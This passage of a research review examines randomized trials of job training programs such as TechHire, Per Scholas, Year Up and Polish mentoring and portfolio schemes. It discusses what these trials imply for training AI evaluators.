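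*Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Gasper, Baier and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at five of the 53 sites. The researchers hoped to enroll 1,434 people but enrolled 952, because three of the sites struggled to recruit. A lottery gave 518 people a place and put the other 434 in the control group. *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper, 2024) reports on the same people into the third year. The courses took between three months and two years, so even people on the longest ones should have finished by then.

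| Outcome | Offered a place | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Started occupational training | 86% | 32% |
| Completed it | 43% | 21% |
| Gained a professional certificate or license | 34% | 15% |
| Had a job closely related to their latest training | 46% | 37% |
| Worked at some point in the third year | About 76% | About 80% |
| Average earnings in the third year | About $22,000 | About $22,000 |

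The first four rows come from a survey taken about 20 months after the lottery, and the last two from the third-year follow-up. Employment was slightly lower among people with a place, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The offer led 54 more people in every 100 to start a course but only 21 more to finish one, so about four in ten of the additional starters completed their training. In the control group, where people had to find their own courses, two-thirds of those who started one finished it. A free place probably attracted people who were less committed or had less time. Program staff said that many trainees needed to earn money, had family or transport problems, or had joined without enough screening for interest and fit. If a fellowship for AI evaluators expanded quickly, its additional recruits might also be less likely to finish than its first ones.

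People with a place in the program were 14 percentage points more likely than the control group to complete IT training, but no more likely to work in IT, though they were more likely to work in healthcare. The department had wanted training for middle- and high-skilled work, but at three of the five sites most courses prepared people for entry-level jobs. Employers were largely unwilling to provide internships or give graduates preference in hiring, and staff at all five sites said that employers wanted people with experience. More than 70 percent of trainees who had trouble finding a job in their field named lack of experience as an obstacle. Only one site employed someone throughout the program to find openings for graduates.

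These employers' heavy use of H-1B workers suggested that they were short of skilled staff, but they were still reluctant to hire beginners with a certificate. Similarly, METR's unfilled positions don't show that it would hire graduates of a short course.

Gasper and colleagues attribute the lack of an earnings gain to low completion, entry-level courses and weak ties with employers. They note that some similar programs had raised completion by more, including Per Scholas, an IT training program with better employment results, which raised it by 37 points. The pandemic, which reached almost all the participants by their second year of follow-up, may also have contributed by removing some of the jobs that graduates would otherwise have taken. It affected both groups alike, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

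The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the second year, people with a place earned $18,699 and the control group earned $17,997. The published p-value for this $702 difference, 0.53, implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −$1,500 to $2,900. The second year also had one promising result. People who had been out of work for at least seven months when they joined had an employment rate 15 percentage points higher than that of similar people in the control group. By the third year, the effects no longer differed significantly between any of the subgroups the researchers examined.

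At the five trial sites, people who had lost the lottery were earning as much by the third year as people who had won it. Without that comparison, the grants could have looked successful. The Department of Labor reports that 59 percent of participants earned more in the second year after joining than in the year before, and that the average increase was $8,087. These gains don't show that the training worked, because people often apply for training just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and many would have recovered without it.

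### Weak training or a well-trained control group

Most of the training in the Workforce Investment Act trial would have happened without the program's funds, which could explain the flat earnings there. A small difference in training between the program and control groups could also explain the flat earnings at Reboot Northwest, the Portland program. People with a place there attended about twice as much occupational training as people at the other Ready to Work sites, but so much was available locally that the researchers could not detect a difference in training from the control group. The Portland result is therefore no evidence that 18 weeks of training are useless. JVS in San Francisco provides a fairer test because it had the largest difference in training of the four sites, at six weeks. Its estimated earnings gain was $503 a quarter, or 5 percent. That estimate and the rise in IT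 employment are consistent with a modestly useful program whose trial was too small to confirm the benefit.

TechHire is harder to explain this way. Gasper and colleagues point out that the control group could take the same or nearly the same courses, sometimes at the same college, but 68 percent of the control group had not started any occupational training by the time of the survey. The program brought in many people who would not otherwise have trained, and their earnings did not noticeably improve.

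It is still unclear how much completing a course raised earnings. If each of the 21 additional completers per 100 people had gained $5,000 a year, and nobody else had gained anything, average earnings would have risen by about $1,050, which is well within the second-year margin of error. The evidence against the program as a whole is therefore stronger than the evidence against the courses. The program enrolled people who often didn't finish, and it sent those who did to employers who had not agreed to consider them.

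Earnings gains might appear after more than three years, but evidence from other programs is discouraging. Abt Global summarizes evaluations of ten training programs for people with low incomes. All ten increased the number of people with credentials, but after six years only one, Year Up, had raised earnings. Most of the credentials were short-term, and the others may not have raised earnings because their training was too similar to what people could get elsewhere.

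A randomized trial of such a course might start with a large service contrast, because few formal courses compete with it. But an engineer who lost the lottery could still learn a good deal from published evaluations, open-source tools and colleagues. A follow-up survey like the ones in these trials, which covered courses, workshops and placements, would miss most of that learning. The researchers would then overestimate the service contrast and might wrongly blame the course for a small effect.

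## Sector-focused programs that raised earnings for years

Sector-focused programs try to avoid TechHire's problems with dropouts and reluctant employers by screening applicants and finding out which jobs local employers need to fill before training starts. In three of the four evaluations that Katz and colleagues examined, people given a place earned 14 to 39 percent more than the control group in the second year. The fourth covered a longer program whose gains came later. But results varied widely between providers, even those that followed the same model.

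### One model at four providers

MDRC, a nonprofit research organization, evaluated WorkAdvance, a model that four local organizations used in different places and industries (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022, *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*). Between June 2011 and June 2013, the trial enrolled 2,564 people who were unemployed or earned less than $15 an hour and whose family incomes were below twice the federal poverty line. A lottery decided who could join the local program. Everyone else could still use other services in the area.

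The model had five steps. Staff first screened applicants, mainly for reading and math, and in some places for drug use. Applicants also had to attend interviews and other sessions before they could enroll, which probably discouraged the less motivated. Those admitted then attended 5 to 12 sessions of career preparation, most lasting a full day. Next they trained for a particular occupation, working toward a credential that employers in the industry recognize. Staff who knew those employers then helped graduates find jobs. After that, staff kept in touch with the graduates and their employers, gave advice on the next career move, and helped people who lost a job find another quickly.

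The last step was the newest part of the model. Its designers wanted people to get into an industry and then move up in it, although earlier studies of this kind of support had mixed results.

| Provider | Target sector | Occupational training | Had a college degree at entry | Earnings gain, year 2 | Earnings gain, year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, Bronx | Information technology | 15 weeks | 30% | 26% | 14% |
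| St. Nicks Alliance, Brooklyn | Environmental remediation | 5 to 12 weeks | 17% | None detected | None detected |
| Madison Strategies Group, Tulsa | Transportation, manufacturing | 2 to 32 weeks | 10% | At least 12% | None detected |
| Towards Employment, northeast Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 2 to 32 weeks | 10% | At least 12% | None detected |

Together, the four programs raised earnings by 14 percent in the second year and by 12 percent in 2018, when most people were in their sixth or seventh year. These averages overstate how dependable the model was. The US Department of Labor reviewed the year-seven results and found that the combined gain came mainly from the very large effect at Per Scholas. MDRC had earlier reported the same pattern for 2017 and 2018, with a clear rise in average earnings at Per Scholas but not at the other three.

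### Per Scholas and St. Nicks Alliance

Per Scholas prepared people for entry-level IT jobs, such as help desk technician or field technician. Employers who hire for these jobs helped shape the curriculum, and trainees worked toward standard industry certificates in computer repair and networking. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), staff looked for applicants who could finish the course and do well in IT, but turned away those so well qualified that they could easily find a job without it. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, paid for the trial's long-term follow-ups.

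Most selective programs pick the strongest applicants, including many who would have found similar jobs anyway. Per Scholas excluded those people, so it gave up some easy placements, but its training could make a bigger difference to the people it admitted. A fellowship for AI evaluators that admits the applicants with the best publication records probably adds fewer specialists than its graduates' careers suggest. It could instead look for people who are capable of the work but unlikely to get into it soon, such as a security engineer with no contacts in AI. Finding them would take more effort than ranking applicants by their résumés.

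About 79 percent of the people offered a place at Per Scholas completed the training within 18 months, compared with 43 percent in the TechHire trial. Of those offered a place, 54 percent had a credential relevant to IT, compared with 8 percent of the control group. PR Newswire's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings*, a 2016 announcement of MDRC's two-year results, reports that Per Scholas raised employment in IT, its target sector, by 41 percentage points. The San Francisco program in the Ready to Work trial, which also taught technology skills, raised IT employment by 11 points.

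The program cost $5,754 per participant, or about $8,000 in 2025 dollars. Dividing by the effect on IT employment gives a rough cost per added specialist:

$8,000 / 0.41 ≈ $20,000

That is less than a tenth of the lowest annual salary METR advertises for someone to run its evaluations. Money would not be much of an obstacle if a course could add evaluators at a similar price. But Per Scholas prepared people for jobs that a newcomer can do after 15 weeks, and help desks have far more openings for newcomers than organizations like METR do.

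St. Nicks Alliance trained people in environmental remediation, which means cleaning up contaminated buildings and land. People offered a place earned no more in the second year than the control group, even though the offer raised the share who worked in the target sector by more than 12 percentage points. The offer also raised the share who received any education or training by 21 points, close to the 27 points at Madison Strategies, the highest of the four programs. A small difference in training between the two groups therefore doesn't explain the weak results the way it might at Reboot Northwest in Portland.

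The earnings data suggest that the jobs people got through St. Nicks paid no better than the ones they would have found by themselves, although a count of people entering the occupation would have made the program look moderately successful. After subtracting the cost of services that the control group used, St. Nicks was also the most expensive of the four programs, at $7,527 per person in 2018 dollars, compared with $4,459 at Per Scholas.

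The later results for St. Nicks are a little better. In year seven, more of the people offered a place there earned at least $40,000 than did people in the control group, although average earnings did not clearly rise. This could be a delayed benefit for some trainees, or it could be chance, since the researchers made two main comparisons at each of four sites.

Several things could explain why Per Scholas did so much better. It had been running sector-focused training for years, while St. Nicks had a decade of experience with vocational training but had not used all the parts of this model. IT may have offered better jobs than remediation. Per Scholas trainees were also more likely to have a degree and less likely to have a criminal conviction (10 percent, compared with 20 percent at St. Nicks). The local economy is a less likely reason, because both programs were in New York City at the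 same time. The lottery can't show which explanation is right because it only assigned people at each site to the program or a control group, and did not assign industries or applicants to the providers.

Kanengiser and Schaberg report that a provider's previous experience strongly influenced how it implemented the model. This matters for plans to train more evaluators quickly, because new providers would have to do much of the work. Accenture, for instance, has money and trainers, but a company new to evaluating frontier AI might need several cohorts to learn whom to admit and what to teach.

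### Earnings over ten years

Per Scholas had already raised earnings in an earlier trial, which enrolled 443 adults around 2004. Trainees at that time mostly learned to repair computers and fix network faults, and many went on to internships refurbishing old machines. In the second year, people given a place in the program earned $19,343, 32 percent more than the control group's $14,680. Participants reported these earnings themselves, and the researchers had follow-up data for only 78 percent of them. The WorkAdvance trial improved on this by using official wage records, which covered 99 percent of its 700 participants at Per Scholas.

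MDRC published ten-year results from WorkAdvance in 2025. The later years at Per Scholas, as tabulated by Arnold Ventures, were as follows:

| Year after the lottery | Offered a place | Control group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 (14%) | 0.027 |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 (15%) | 0.030 |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 (6%) | 0.367 |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 (5%) | 0.489 |

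Over the decade, people offered a place earned about $42,000 (16 percent) more than the control group. MDRC estimated earnings for two missing quarters and did not test the total for statistical significance. But the gains were statistically significant in every year from the second to the eighth, which is remarkable for a 15-week adult retraining course that costs $8,000.

It's hard to tell whether the benefit then faded. The difference fell by more than half between years eight and nine, but people's earnings spread out as they get older, which makes the estimates less precise. The p-value for year ten implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −$3,600 to $7,600, which includes both zero and the year-eight gain. The control group's average earnings rose by $3,500 between years eight and nine while the Per Scholas group's hardly moved, so the control group may have been catching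 up. Year nine also fell between mid-2019 and mid-2022, depending on when a person joined, and the pandemic disrupted the job market for much of that time.

Most of the gain came from better jobs. In year two, the share of people with a job paying more than $15 an hour was 16 percentage points higher among those offered a place than in the control group. In year three, 81 percent of those offered a place were employed, against 75 percent of the control group, but from year five onward the two groups were about equally likely to work. A program that only speeds up a job search would instead produce an early rise in employment that disappears once the control group has found similar work.

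### Whether the training itself mattered

WorkAdvance graduates received several kinds of help, any of which could have raised their earnings. Katz and colleagues describe three explanations and what each predicts.

Employers may provide too little training in skills that are useful to their competitors. A company that pays to train a technician loses part of its investment if the technician leaves for another company, and workers often can't afford the training themselves. An outside program can fill the gap, and the gains should last because the reason for the shortage remains. This fits AI evaluation well, because METR competes with AI companies for staff and so risks paying to train evaluators for them. A funder that cares about the whole field has more reason to pay than any single employer does.

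The second explanation is that a provider in close touch with employers may notice new skill needs early and change its courses before colleges and other workers catch up. Its graduates would then earn more while the skill was scarce, and their advantage would shrink as more people learned it. Per Scholas, for example, moved from computer repair to a wider range of IT skills between its two trials.

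Finally, the training might have contributed little. Employers may overlook qualified people who lack a degree or the right contacts, and the program may have helped mainly by preparing those people for interviews and vouching for them. If so, they should do just as well with that help and no training.

Two of the providers, Madison Strategies and Towards Employment, accidentally produced some evidence on this third possibility. At first they sent some people straight into jobs and others into training. In the fall of 2012, about halfway through enrollment, both switched to training most people first. The programs had larger effects on people who joined after the switch. Since applicants in both periods went through similar screening and got help finding work, Katz and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the training mattered.

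They rightly call the evidence suggestive. Within each period, a lottery decided who got a place and who went into the control group, so the estimated effect for each period is sound. No lottery assigned people to one period or the other, however, so the change between periods may have other causes. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment were both new to this approach, and according to the 2016 announcement of the results, their growing experience explains part of the improvement. The economy was also recovering from a deep recession, which may have made employers more willing to hire trainees, and different kinds of people may have applied later on. The switch was also incomplete, because some people had gone into training first from the start.

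A stronger test would give everyone job-search help and choose by lottery who also gets training. The Workforce Investment Act trial came close to this and found no detectable gain from training funds, but the funds led to little additional training, and the courses often did not match what employers wanted. The two results are compatible if training raises earnings mainly when employers have helped choose it, but neither trial tested that directly.

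The other two explanations differ on whether gains should fade. When Katz and colleagues wrote in 2021, the WorkAdvance and Year Up gains had held up well for five years or more, which favored the view that employers persistently provide too little training. The smaller differences at Per Scholas in years nine and ten fit the second explanation better, but they are too imprecise to decide between the two.

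The order of importance is probably different for AI evaluators than it was in WorkAdvance. A machine learning researcher with several publications doesn't need a program's help to get employers to read an application, and is less likely to need interview practice. The researcher may still lack knowledge of evaluation that no employer has time to teach. Someone entering from a neighboring field, such as a hospital laboratory or an accounting firm, may need both that knowledge and an introduction to employers.

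### Year Up

Year Up produced the largest gains of these programs and was one of the most intensive. *Benefits that Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022) reports on a trial that tracked the earnings of 2,544 people for seven years using federal wage records. Participants were aged 18 to 24 and had finished high school, but were neither studying nor working full time. Staff selected people who seemed motivated and whose personal difficulties looked manageable.

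Year Up participants spent six months in full-time classes in IT and financial services, where they also practiced writing, giving presentations and behaving professionally in an office. They then spent six months as full-time interns in entry-level jobs, often at large companies. The program paid them a small weekly stipend throughout, gave them mentors, and helped them look for a job at the end. Partner colleges awarded credit for the courses.

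After 18 months, 46 percent of the people offered a place were working in one of the target occupations, compared with 18 percent of the control group. The share with a job paying at least $15 an hour rose from 15 to 46 percent. Katz and colleagues put the earnings gain at about 40 percent in the second and third years and 34 percent in the fifth.

People offered a place in Year Up earned $8,251, or 30 percent, more than the control group in the seventh year, according to Arnold Ventures' 2026 summary of the trial. The percentage gain fell over time because the control group's earnings grew, but the dollar gain showed no sign of shrinking. Unlike the gain in WorkAdvance, it was large at nearly all of the eight sites, so the result did not depend on one exceptional site.

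Year Up cost about $28,290 per participant, several times as much as Per Scholas. Employers covered $16,700 of this, or 59 percent, through payments to Year Up for its interns, leaving $11,590 for other funders. Katz and colleagues report that the benefits to society over five years came to $1.66 for each dollar of net cost, mostly from higher earnings.

The employers' payments also helped show that the program taught something useful. A company that pays thousands of dollars for an intern has a reason to give that person real work and to complain if the intern is poorly prepared. Graduates left with six months of work experience, which TechHire's trainees often lacked.

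Everyone offered a place had access to both the internship and the classes, so the trial can't separate their effects. The internship may have been important, because Year Up had a larger effect on earnings than Per Scholas even though it raised the share of people with a relevant credential by 21 percentage points, less than half the increase at Per Scholas. But the two programs took different kinds of people, and Year Up lasted more than three times as long.

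Internships would suit AI evaluation in principle, since much of the work involves judgement that people pick up from colleagues. But evaluators are already scarce, and an organization of 35 people that took ten interns would need several of its evaluators to supervise them, which would leave less time for testing models. A large company can absorb interns more easily, but one that builds frontier AI is an awkward place to train the people who are later supposed to audit it. Funding might be easier to arrange, since AI companies could help pay for placements at independent organizations, provided they had no say in who was chosen.

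Year Up later developed a version that used college instructors and other college resources, potentially making it cheaper and easier to expand. *Improvement Testing in the Year Up Professional Training Corps Program* (Fein and Maynard, 2022) reports two small studies of this version. The first found no increase in average earnings, or in the number of months people spent in college, during the two years after the program. A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but it would have been more likely to detect a gain as large as the original program's, which was around $8,000 a year. The result therefore suggests that the college version may have been less effective.

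The second study tested a way to reduce dropout, a known weakness of the program. Staff gave a randomly chosen group of participants extra coaching, mostly about difficulties in their college classes. The coaching raised the share who completed the first six months by 10 percentage points but had no clear effect on later earnings for the group as a whole. The first cohort gained nothing, while the second, whose coaches used a refined version, did much better. Fein and Maynard regard the college program as unfinished and expect that improvements like this one may need several rounds of revision.

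Coaching solved the immediate problem of dropout but did not reliably solve the more important one. Providers of evaluator training could make the same mistake if they judged a new version of a course by how many people finish it.

### One to three years of college

Project QUEST, in San Antonio, took longer to produce results. It supports low-income adults, most of them Hispanic women, while they study full time at community colleges for health care jobs such as nursing. The courses take one to three years, and longer for people who first need to improve their reading and math. The program's staff mainly provide guidance and practical support.

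For the first two years, people with a place in Project QUEST earned slightly less than the control group because many of them were still studying. A clear gain appeared in the fourth year. In the ninth, they earned $33,496, 20 percent more than the control group's $28,006, according to Straight Talk on Evidence. It puts the program's cost at about $11,700 per person, which excludes the colleges' own spending. The gain was still about 15 percent in year eleven, but Arnold Ventures' *Long-term 9- and 11-year earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* rates the statistical evidence for that year as weaker.

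A researcher who checked on Project QUEST after two years would have called it a failure. Training that prepares AI evaluators for senior work, such as leading an audit, could also look like a failure that early. The White House accord gives companies a few months to hire auditors and agree on standards, which is too soon for a program as long as a nursing degree to help. A program of that length might still be the right model for people who would lead audits in the 2030s, if employers and funders were willing to wait.

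Hospitals use much the same nursing qualifications from one decade to the next, so a student can spend three years earning one and be confident that employers will still want it. AI evaluation changes faster, and METR expects to replace its best-known measure within 18 months. A long program for evaluators would therefore have to concentrate on subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, experimental design, security and careful writing, and leave current methods until near the end.

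### Repeating a success somewhere else

A small number of organizations produced the strongest results, and other programs with a similar focus have done less well. Kanengiser and Schaberg point to the federal Health Profession Opportunity Grants, which paid for health care training for people with low incomes and had not raised earnings after three years. Each grantee ran its own version, so the grants did not test one model, but the results suggest that choosing an industry with many vacancies is not enough to raise earnings.

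Per Scholas has produced large gains in two trials, but both took place at its original site in the Bronx. It has since opened centers in other cities. Arnold Ventures' *RCT evaluation of the Per Scholas workforce training program* describes a trial in Washington, D.C., and Columbus, Ohio, with a planned enrollment of 700 people at each site. The main outcome is earnings in the third year after the lottery. With 1,400 people in all, the trial should be able to detect a gain little more than half the size of those in the Bronx.

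The project began in 2019 and runs until 2027. Arnold Ventures lists it as ongoing, and there are no earnings results yet, so nobody knows how much of the success in the Bronx came from the model rather than the people who ran it there. This matters for expanding a good evaluator fellowship by opening branches, because the founders and their contacts can't be at every branch.

Another trial covers a format that would be much easier to expand. In 2022 Google launched a $100 million fund to help people earn its online certificates in fields such as cybersecurity, IT support and data analytics. Nonprofits, including Per Scholas and Merit America, add coaching, preparation for job applications and contact with employers. According to MDRC's *Can a Remote Sectoral Training Model Foster Inclusive Economic Mobility?*, learners can pay with an interest-free loan, which they start to repay only when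 they have a job that pays above a set amount.

This arrangement reduces the risk for learners, but the providers' incentives are less satisfactory. Social Finance (2023), the nonprofit that manages the fund, says that providers receive one payment when a learner takes out a loan and another that depends on results such as graduation and job placement rates. A provider can improve those rates by teaching better, but also by admitting people who would have found a good job without the course, the same people Per Scholas tried to turn away in the Bronx. A funder who paid for evaluator training by placement would create the same temptation, and it would be stronger in a field where the best applicants are already close to being hired.

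MDRC is measuring Merit America's effect with a lottery and quasi-experimental methods. So far it has published only early findings, on people who enrolled between 2022 and 2025, which Social Finance's *Expanding Access to Tech Careers* summarizes. Many learners said the loan was essential. Those who reached the main part of the course generally made good progress, but people often had difficulty when they began to look for work.

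Per Scholas has welcomed the report as support for its approach of combining certificates with coaching and close ties to employers. The Bronx trials support that approach, but the new report can't yet, because it describes how learners fared without estimating how they would have fared otherwise. The lottery at Merit America should eventually provide that estimate for a course taught largely online, the format in which a certificate for AI evaluators would most easily reach many people.

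## Mentoring and portfolio projects for women entering technology in Poland

Most participants in the American trials had to learn a trade before anyone would hire them. People who might become AI evaluators often have much of the technical skill already, but may lack experience of the work, a contact in the field or something to show an employer. *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) reports two randomized trials in Poland that tested help for people in a similar position. The researchers worked with Dare IT, a Polish organization that helps women move into technology jobs. The applicants had spent time learning skills such as programming or interface design but did not yet work in technology.

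The women in the two trials were better educated than the people in most retraining trials. In the mentoring trial, about half had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and about 45 percent had a master's degree. In the portfolio trial, 40 percent had a STEM degree. Nearly half of the women in each trial were over 30, and on average they had worked for seven years or more.

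### How the lotteries worked

Dare IT's mentoring program pairs each participant with a woman who works in technology, and the two meet every week for four months. The mentors are volunteers, and there are far too few for everyone who applies. In spring 2021, more than 1,000 women applied for 150 places.

Athey and Palikot asked each mentor to choose two candidates, and a computer then picked one of them at random for mentoring. This gave mentors a say in whom they mentored, which an ordinary lottery would not have done. Of the 160 mentors, 151 agreed. The other nine did not want to spend time choosing someone they might never mentor. Because mentors chose both candidates, the women in the control group had impressed them as much as the participants had.

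The portfolio program, Challenges, was new. Before designing it, the researchers and Dare IT interviewed hiring managers at twelve Polish technology firms. The managers thought the women who applied lacked practical experience. They had little faith in generic online certificates but said a finished project could change their minds.

Participants in Challenges began with a two-week refresher course, then received six assignments, one every two weeks, each meant to take about eight hours. Specialists at two technology companies based the tasks on their own recent work, and together the tasks led to one finished product, such as the design of a pet adoption app. After each deadline, an expert reviewed a selection of the submissions with the group, and everyone could then revise her own. Participants could also work in teams and help one another online. The program cost about $15 a person, since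 one expert could serve the whole group. Dare IT promised places to the first 100 applicants, whom the researchers left out of the trial. A lottery gave places to 200 of the next 425.

### Effects on employment

Both programs raised the share of women with a technology job:

| Program and time since it ended | With a place | Control group | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
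| Mentoring, 4 months | 42% | 29% | 13 points | About 2 to 24 |
| Mentoring, 12 months | 61% | 46% | 15 points | 4 to 26 |
| Challenges, 4 months | 29% | 20% | 9 points | 0.5 to 17 |
| Challenges, 12 months | 38% | 27% | 11 points | 2 to 21 |

The programs probably helped, but the trials, with 300 to 400 women each, were too small to measure precisely how much. The gains had not faded after a year, but that is a short follow-up compared with the decade of data on Per Scholas, and the control groups could still catch up.

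A few women found jobs between the lottery and the start of the programs, which complicates the comparison. Four of them had won a place with a mentor, and the researchers gave their places to the women who had lost the draw. Among the 147 pairs in which nobody was replaced, the effect of mentoring falls to 12 points and is just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. In the Challenges trial, the researchers left out 17 winners who found technology jobs before the program began. This makes the estimated effect conservative, provided that women in the control group who found jobs in the same weeks still count as employed. Counting the 17 as successes would raise the effect from 11 to 17 points.

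The job data come from LinkedIn profiles, which assistants classified without knowing who had won a place. Almost any job at a technology company counted, except in departments such as finance, law and human resources, so a marketing job at a software firm would qualify. Technical jobs at other companies also counted, but freelance work did not. For Challenges, 24 profiles were missing after a year, mostly for women who had won a place, and the effect falls to 6.5 points under pessimistic assumptions about the missing profiles.

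Mentors may also have urged their mentees to keep their profiles up to date, which would make mentoring look more effective than it was. But better record-keeping should also have raised the number of new jobs listed outside technology, and the mentored women's profiles listed fewer of these than the control group's (4 percent, against 12 percent). It seems more likely that some mentored women turned down other work and held out for a technology job. The share with a new job of any kind rose by only 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

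Athey and Palikot registered the mentoring trial (*Mentoring program experiment*, 2022) in September 2022, months after the mentoring had ended. They chose the definition of a technology job before the twelve-month results existed, but possibly not before the earlier ones. The evidence on pay is much weaker than the evidence on jobs, because only about half of the women in the mentoring trial and a third of those in the Challenges trial answered the main surveys. In both trials, respondents who had been given a place tended to report higher salaries and more job offers.

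Athey and Palikot estimate that Challenges cost roughly $150 per additional technology job. Per Scholas spent about $20,000 for each person it added to the IT workforce. But Per Scholas taught people a new occupation, whereas the women in Challenges had learned the basics before they applied, and partner companies supplied the tasks. The low cost is still encouraging for AI evaluation, where many applicants would also already have the basics.

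### Whether the projects taught skills or made them visible

Challenges might have worked because participants learned something, or because employers could see skills they already had. Applicants had to declare themselves advanced users of the relevant software, and the six assignments took only about 48 hours altogether, which is little time to learn a trade. Women with less than five years of work experience gained 28 points, while those with longer careers had no detectable gain. This fits the idea that a project matters most when an employer has little other evidence of an applicant's ability.

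But women early in their careers may also have had the most to learn. Dare IT did not check applicants' skills, so some may have been weaker than they claimed. Experts pointed out common mistakes, participants corrected their work, and the programmers got an introduction to TypeScript, a language that many web developers use. Athey and Palikot acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of visibility, because the program offered practice, feedback and a finished project together.

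A different trial could separate the effect of gaining skills from the effect of showing work to employers. Everyone would complete the projects, and a lottery would decide who could show them to employers. If only the women allowed to show their projects got more jobs, visibility would be the explanation. Researchers could also give both of Dare IT's original groups the same skills test, marked by people who did not know who had taken part.

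If projects mainly make existing skills visible, a program can fill oversight vacancies quickly by finding capable people whom employers have overlooked. But it doesn't make anyone better at the work, and it will eventually run out of such people. Its participants are also more likely to displace other candidates, unless posts are empty because employers can't tell who is capable. In that case, the projects add people to the field even if participants learn nothing from them.

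METR already tests ability directly, through exercises and a work trial, so it would learn less from a portfolio than the Polish firms did. A portfolio could still help METR decide whom to test. A suitable project might be a small but complete evaluation, with original tasks, checked transcripts and a short report on what the results do and don't establish. But employers may trust finished projects less than they did in 2022, because applicants can now have an AI model do much of the work. An interview about the choices behind the project would be harder to fake.

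Mentoring seems to have worked partly through contacts. Women in the mentoring program had an average of 53 more LinkedIn connections than the control group's 225, while Challenges added none. Women with more than five years of work experience gained 20 points from mentoring and those with less gained nothing detectable, the reverse of the pattern in Challenges. Mothers gained 35 points, compared with 7 for other women. Mentors who had been managers raised employment by 26 points, while other mentors made no measurable difference.

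These comparisons split a small trial into smaller groups, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, they suggest that mentoring suits people who change fields mid-career, as many future evaluators would. Senior evaluators would probably be the most useful mentors. They have little time to spare, but meeting weekly for four months takes much less time than supervising a full-time intern.

### Choosing for promise or for benefit

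The mentors were good at spotting people who would succeed. Of the women they chose who then lost the lottery, 46 percent had a technology job after a year, compared with 29 percent of the eligible applicants whom no mentor chose. Without the lottery, a researcher might have credited mentoring with the whole 32-point gap between the mentored women (61 percent) and the applicants no mentor chose (29 percent), when less than half of it came from the program.

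People who are likely to succeed don't necessarily benefit most from help. In the 2024 version of their paper, Athey and Palikot estimated that the actual allocation of places raised the chance of a technology job by an average of 12 percentage points across the two programs, and that giving the same number of places to the women predicted to benefit most would have raised it by 22. Mentors tended to overlook women who had long careers and lived in small towns.

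To get these figures, the researchers pooled the data on everyone in the two trials and several hundred other applicants, and split them at random into halves. In one half, a statistical model learned how the benefit varied with characteristics such as degree, age, work experience and place of residence. The researchers then used the model to allocate places in the other half, and estimated how much the women it selected would gain. They could not observe this directly, since many of those women had never had a place, so they combined predictions with real outcomes. For a woman who did have a place, the calculation is:

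predicted gain + (actual result − predicted result with a place) ÷ chance of having a place

Suppose that a woman has a predicted 50 percent chance of a job with a place and 30 percent without one, and that a quarter of women like her got places. She got one and found a job, so her score is:

0.2 + (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.25 = 2.2

A gain of 2.2 jobs is impossibly high for one person, but other women's scores will be far too low, and the average over a large group corrects for errors in the predictions. A similar formula gives the scores for women without a place.

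The method assumes that women with the same recorded characteristics respond alike, whether or not a mentor chose them. That is doubtful for mentoring, because no woman whom the mentors rejected ever received it. The mentors had watched application videos, which were not included in the model, and may have noticed who would make good use of their help. The estimate also assumes that mentors would work just as hard with people they hadn't picked.

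In January 2026, Athey and Palikot published a revised analysis of the same trials that is much kinder to the mentors. It measures how much sooner women found a technology job, over a period of 15 months. For each way of choosing 15 percent of the applicants for mentoring, the estimates are:

| Women chosen | Time saved |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.2 months |
| By the mentors | 3.3 months |
| For the highest predicted benefit | 3.6 months |
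| For the best prospects without help | 2.3 months |
| For the worst prospects without help | 1.9 months |

The mentors' choices now look 48 percent better than random ones, and the model improves on them by only about 10 percent. The model would also have selected 70 percent of the women the mentors picked. Matching each person to the program that suits her produces a larger gain. When there are places for 30 percent of applicants, assigning them across both programs by predicted benefit saves 86 percent more time than assigning them at random.

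Since the trials were the same, the change must come from the method, so the ten-point improvement in the 2024 version looks fragile. The new figures are also less certain than their published standard errors suggest. Those errors are 0.1 months or less, which is implausibly small for a trial with 151 mentored women, where the standard error on the main result was more than a third of the effect. The revision does not change the conclusion that choosing the applicants with the best prospects does hardly better than choosing at random. To measure how much its chosen applicants benefit, a fellowship for AI evaluators could copy the mentors' lottery, with each supervisor naming two acceptable candidates for one place.

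### Two American programs without a lottery

Pursuit, a New York nonprofit, planned a trial that might have answered similar questions about a much longer program. Its fellowship gave low-income adults a year of training as software developers and then three years of career support. Those who earned enough afterwards paid back a share of their salaries. WorkRise (2022), a research network and partner in the project, reported that average income rose from $18,000 before the fellowship to $85,000 after graduation, and asked whether the program or its selection of applicants caused the increase. WorkRise said that the economists Lawrence Katz, David Autor and Matthew Notowidigdo would follow winners and losers of a lottery for five years.

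The trial has produced no results and seems not to have gone ahead. Pursuit (2025) described the difficulties in a March account of the design work. Its admissions process picked out the people most likely to succeed, which was hard to combine with a random draw. Some employers had their own hiring arrangements with Pursuit, which left fewer applicants for a lottery. The curriculum kept changing, and a control group would have meant turning away qualified people. Pursuit is now considering how to proceed without a full trial, and it advertises a different program today, built around AI.

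Any program for AI evaluators would face most of these difficulties, but they can be overcome. An oversubscribed program already turns qualified people away, and Dare IT's mentors still had a say in whom they taught. J-PAL's *Randomization's capacity for flexibility*, from the network of researchers who helped design the Pursuit trial, explains that a program can keep changing its teaching and admissions during a study. The trial's design combined several years' intakes to reach a large enough sample. Reaching that sample size would be the hard part for a small fellowship, and pooling the intakes of several fellowships might be quicker than waiting several years.

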